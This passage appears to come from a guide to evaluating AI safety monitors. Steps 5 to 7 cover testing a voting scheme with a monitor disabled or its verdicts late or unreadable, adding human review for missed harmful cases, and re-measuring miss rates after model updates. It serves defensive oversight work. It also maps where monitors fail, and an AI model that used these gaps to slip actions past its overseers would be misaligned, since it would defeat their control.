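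5. Include the voter and its fallback. The assessor repeats part of the test with one monitor switched off, then with a late verdict and an unreadable one, and counts both the harmful cases that get through and the harmless ones that the scheme blocks. If the operator cannot say in advance what the scheme will do in each situation, the safety case should assume that it lets the action through.

6. Try a different kind of check on the cases that got through. If human reviewers or fixed rules catch 16 of the 32, the scheme's miss rate falls to 1.6%. The 95% interval for the new check's catch rate is wide, from 32% to 68%, so it may need more cases of this kind. Reviewers should see these cases mixed with harmless ones, at the pace and in the numbers they would face at work, because a person who expects every case to be harmful will catch more of them.

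7. Repeat the measurement after every update to a model, a prompt or the combining software. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's evaluators, the share of responses that passed its accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses themselves had not become worse. An upgrade could just as suddenly make a monitor too lenient, and that would be harder to notice because it produces fewer alarms. With about 700 fresh harmful cases for each version, the assessor would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the joint miss rate from 3.2% to 6.4%.
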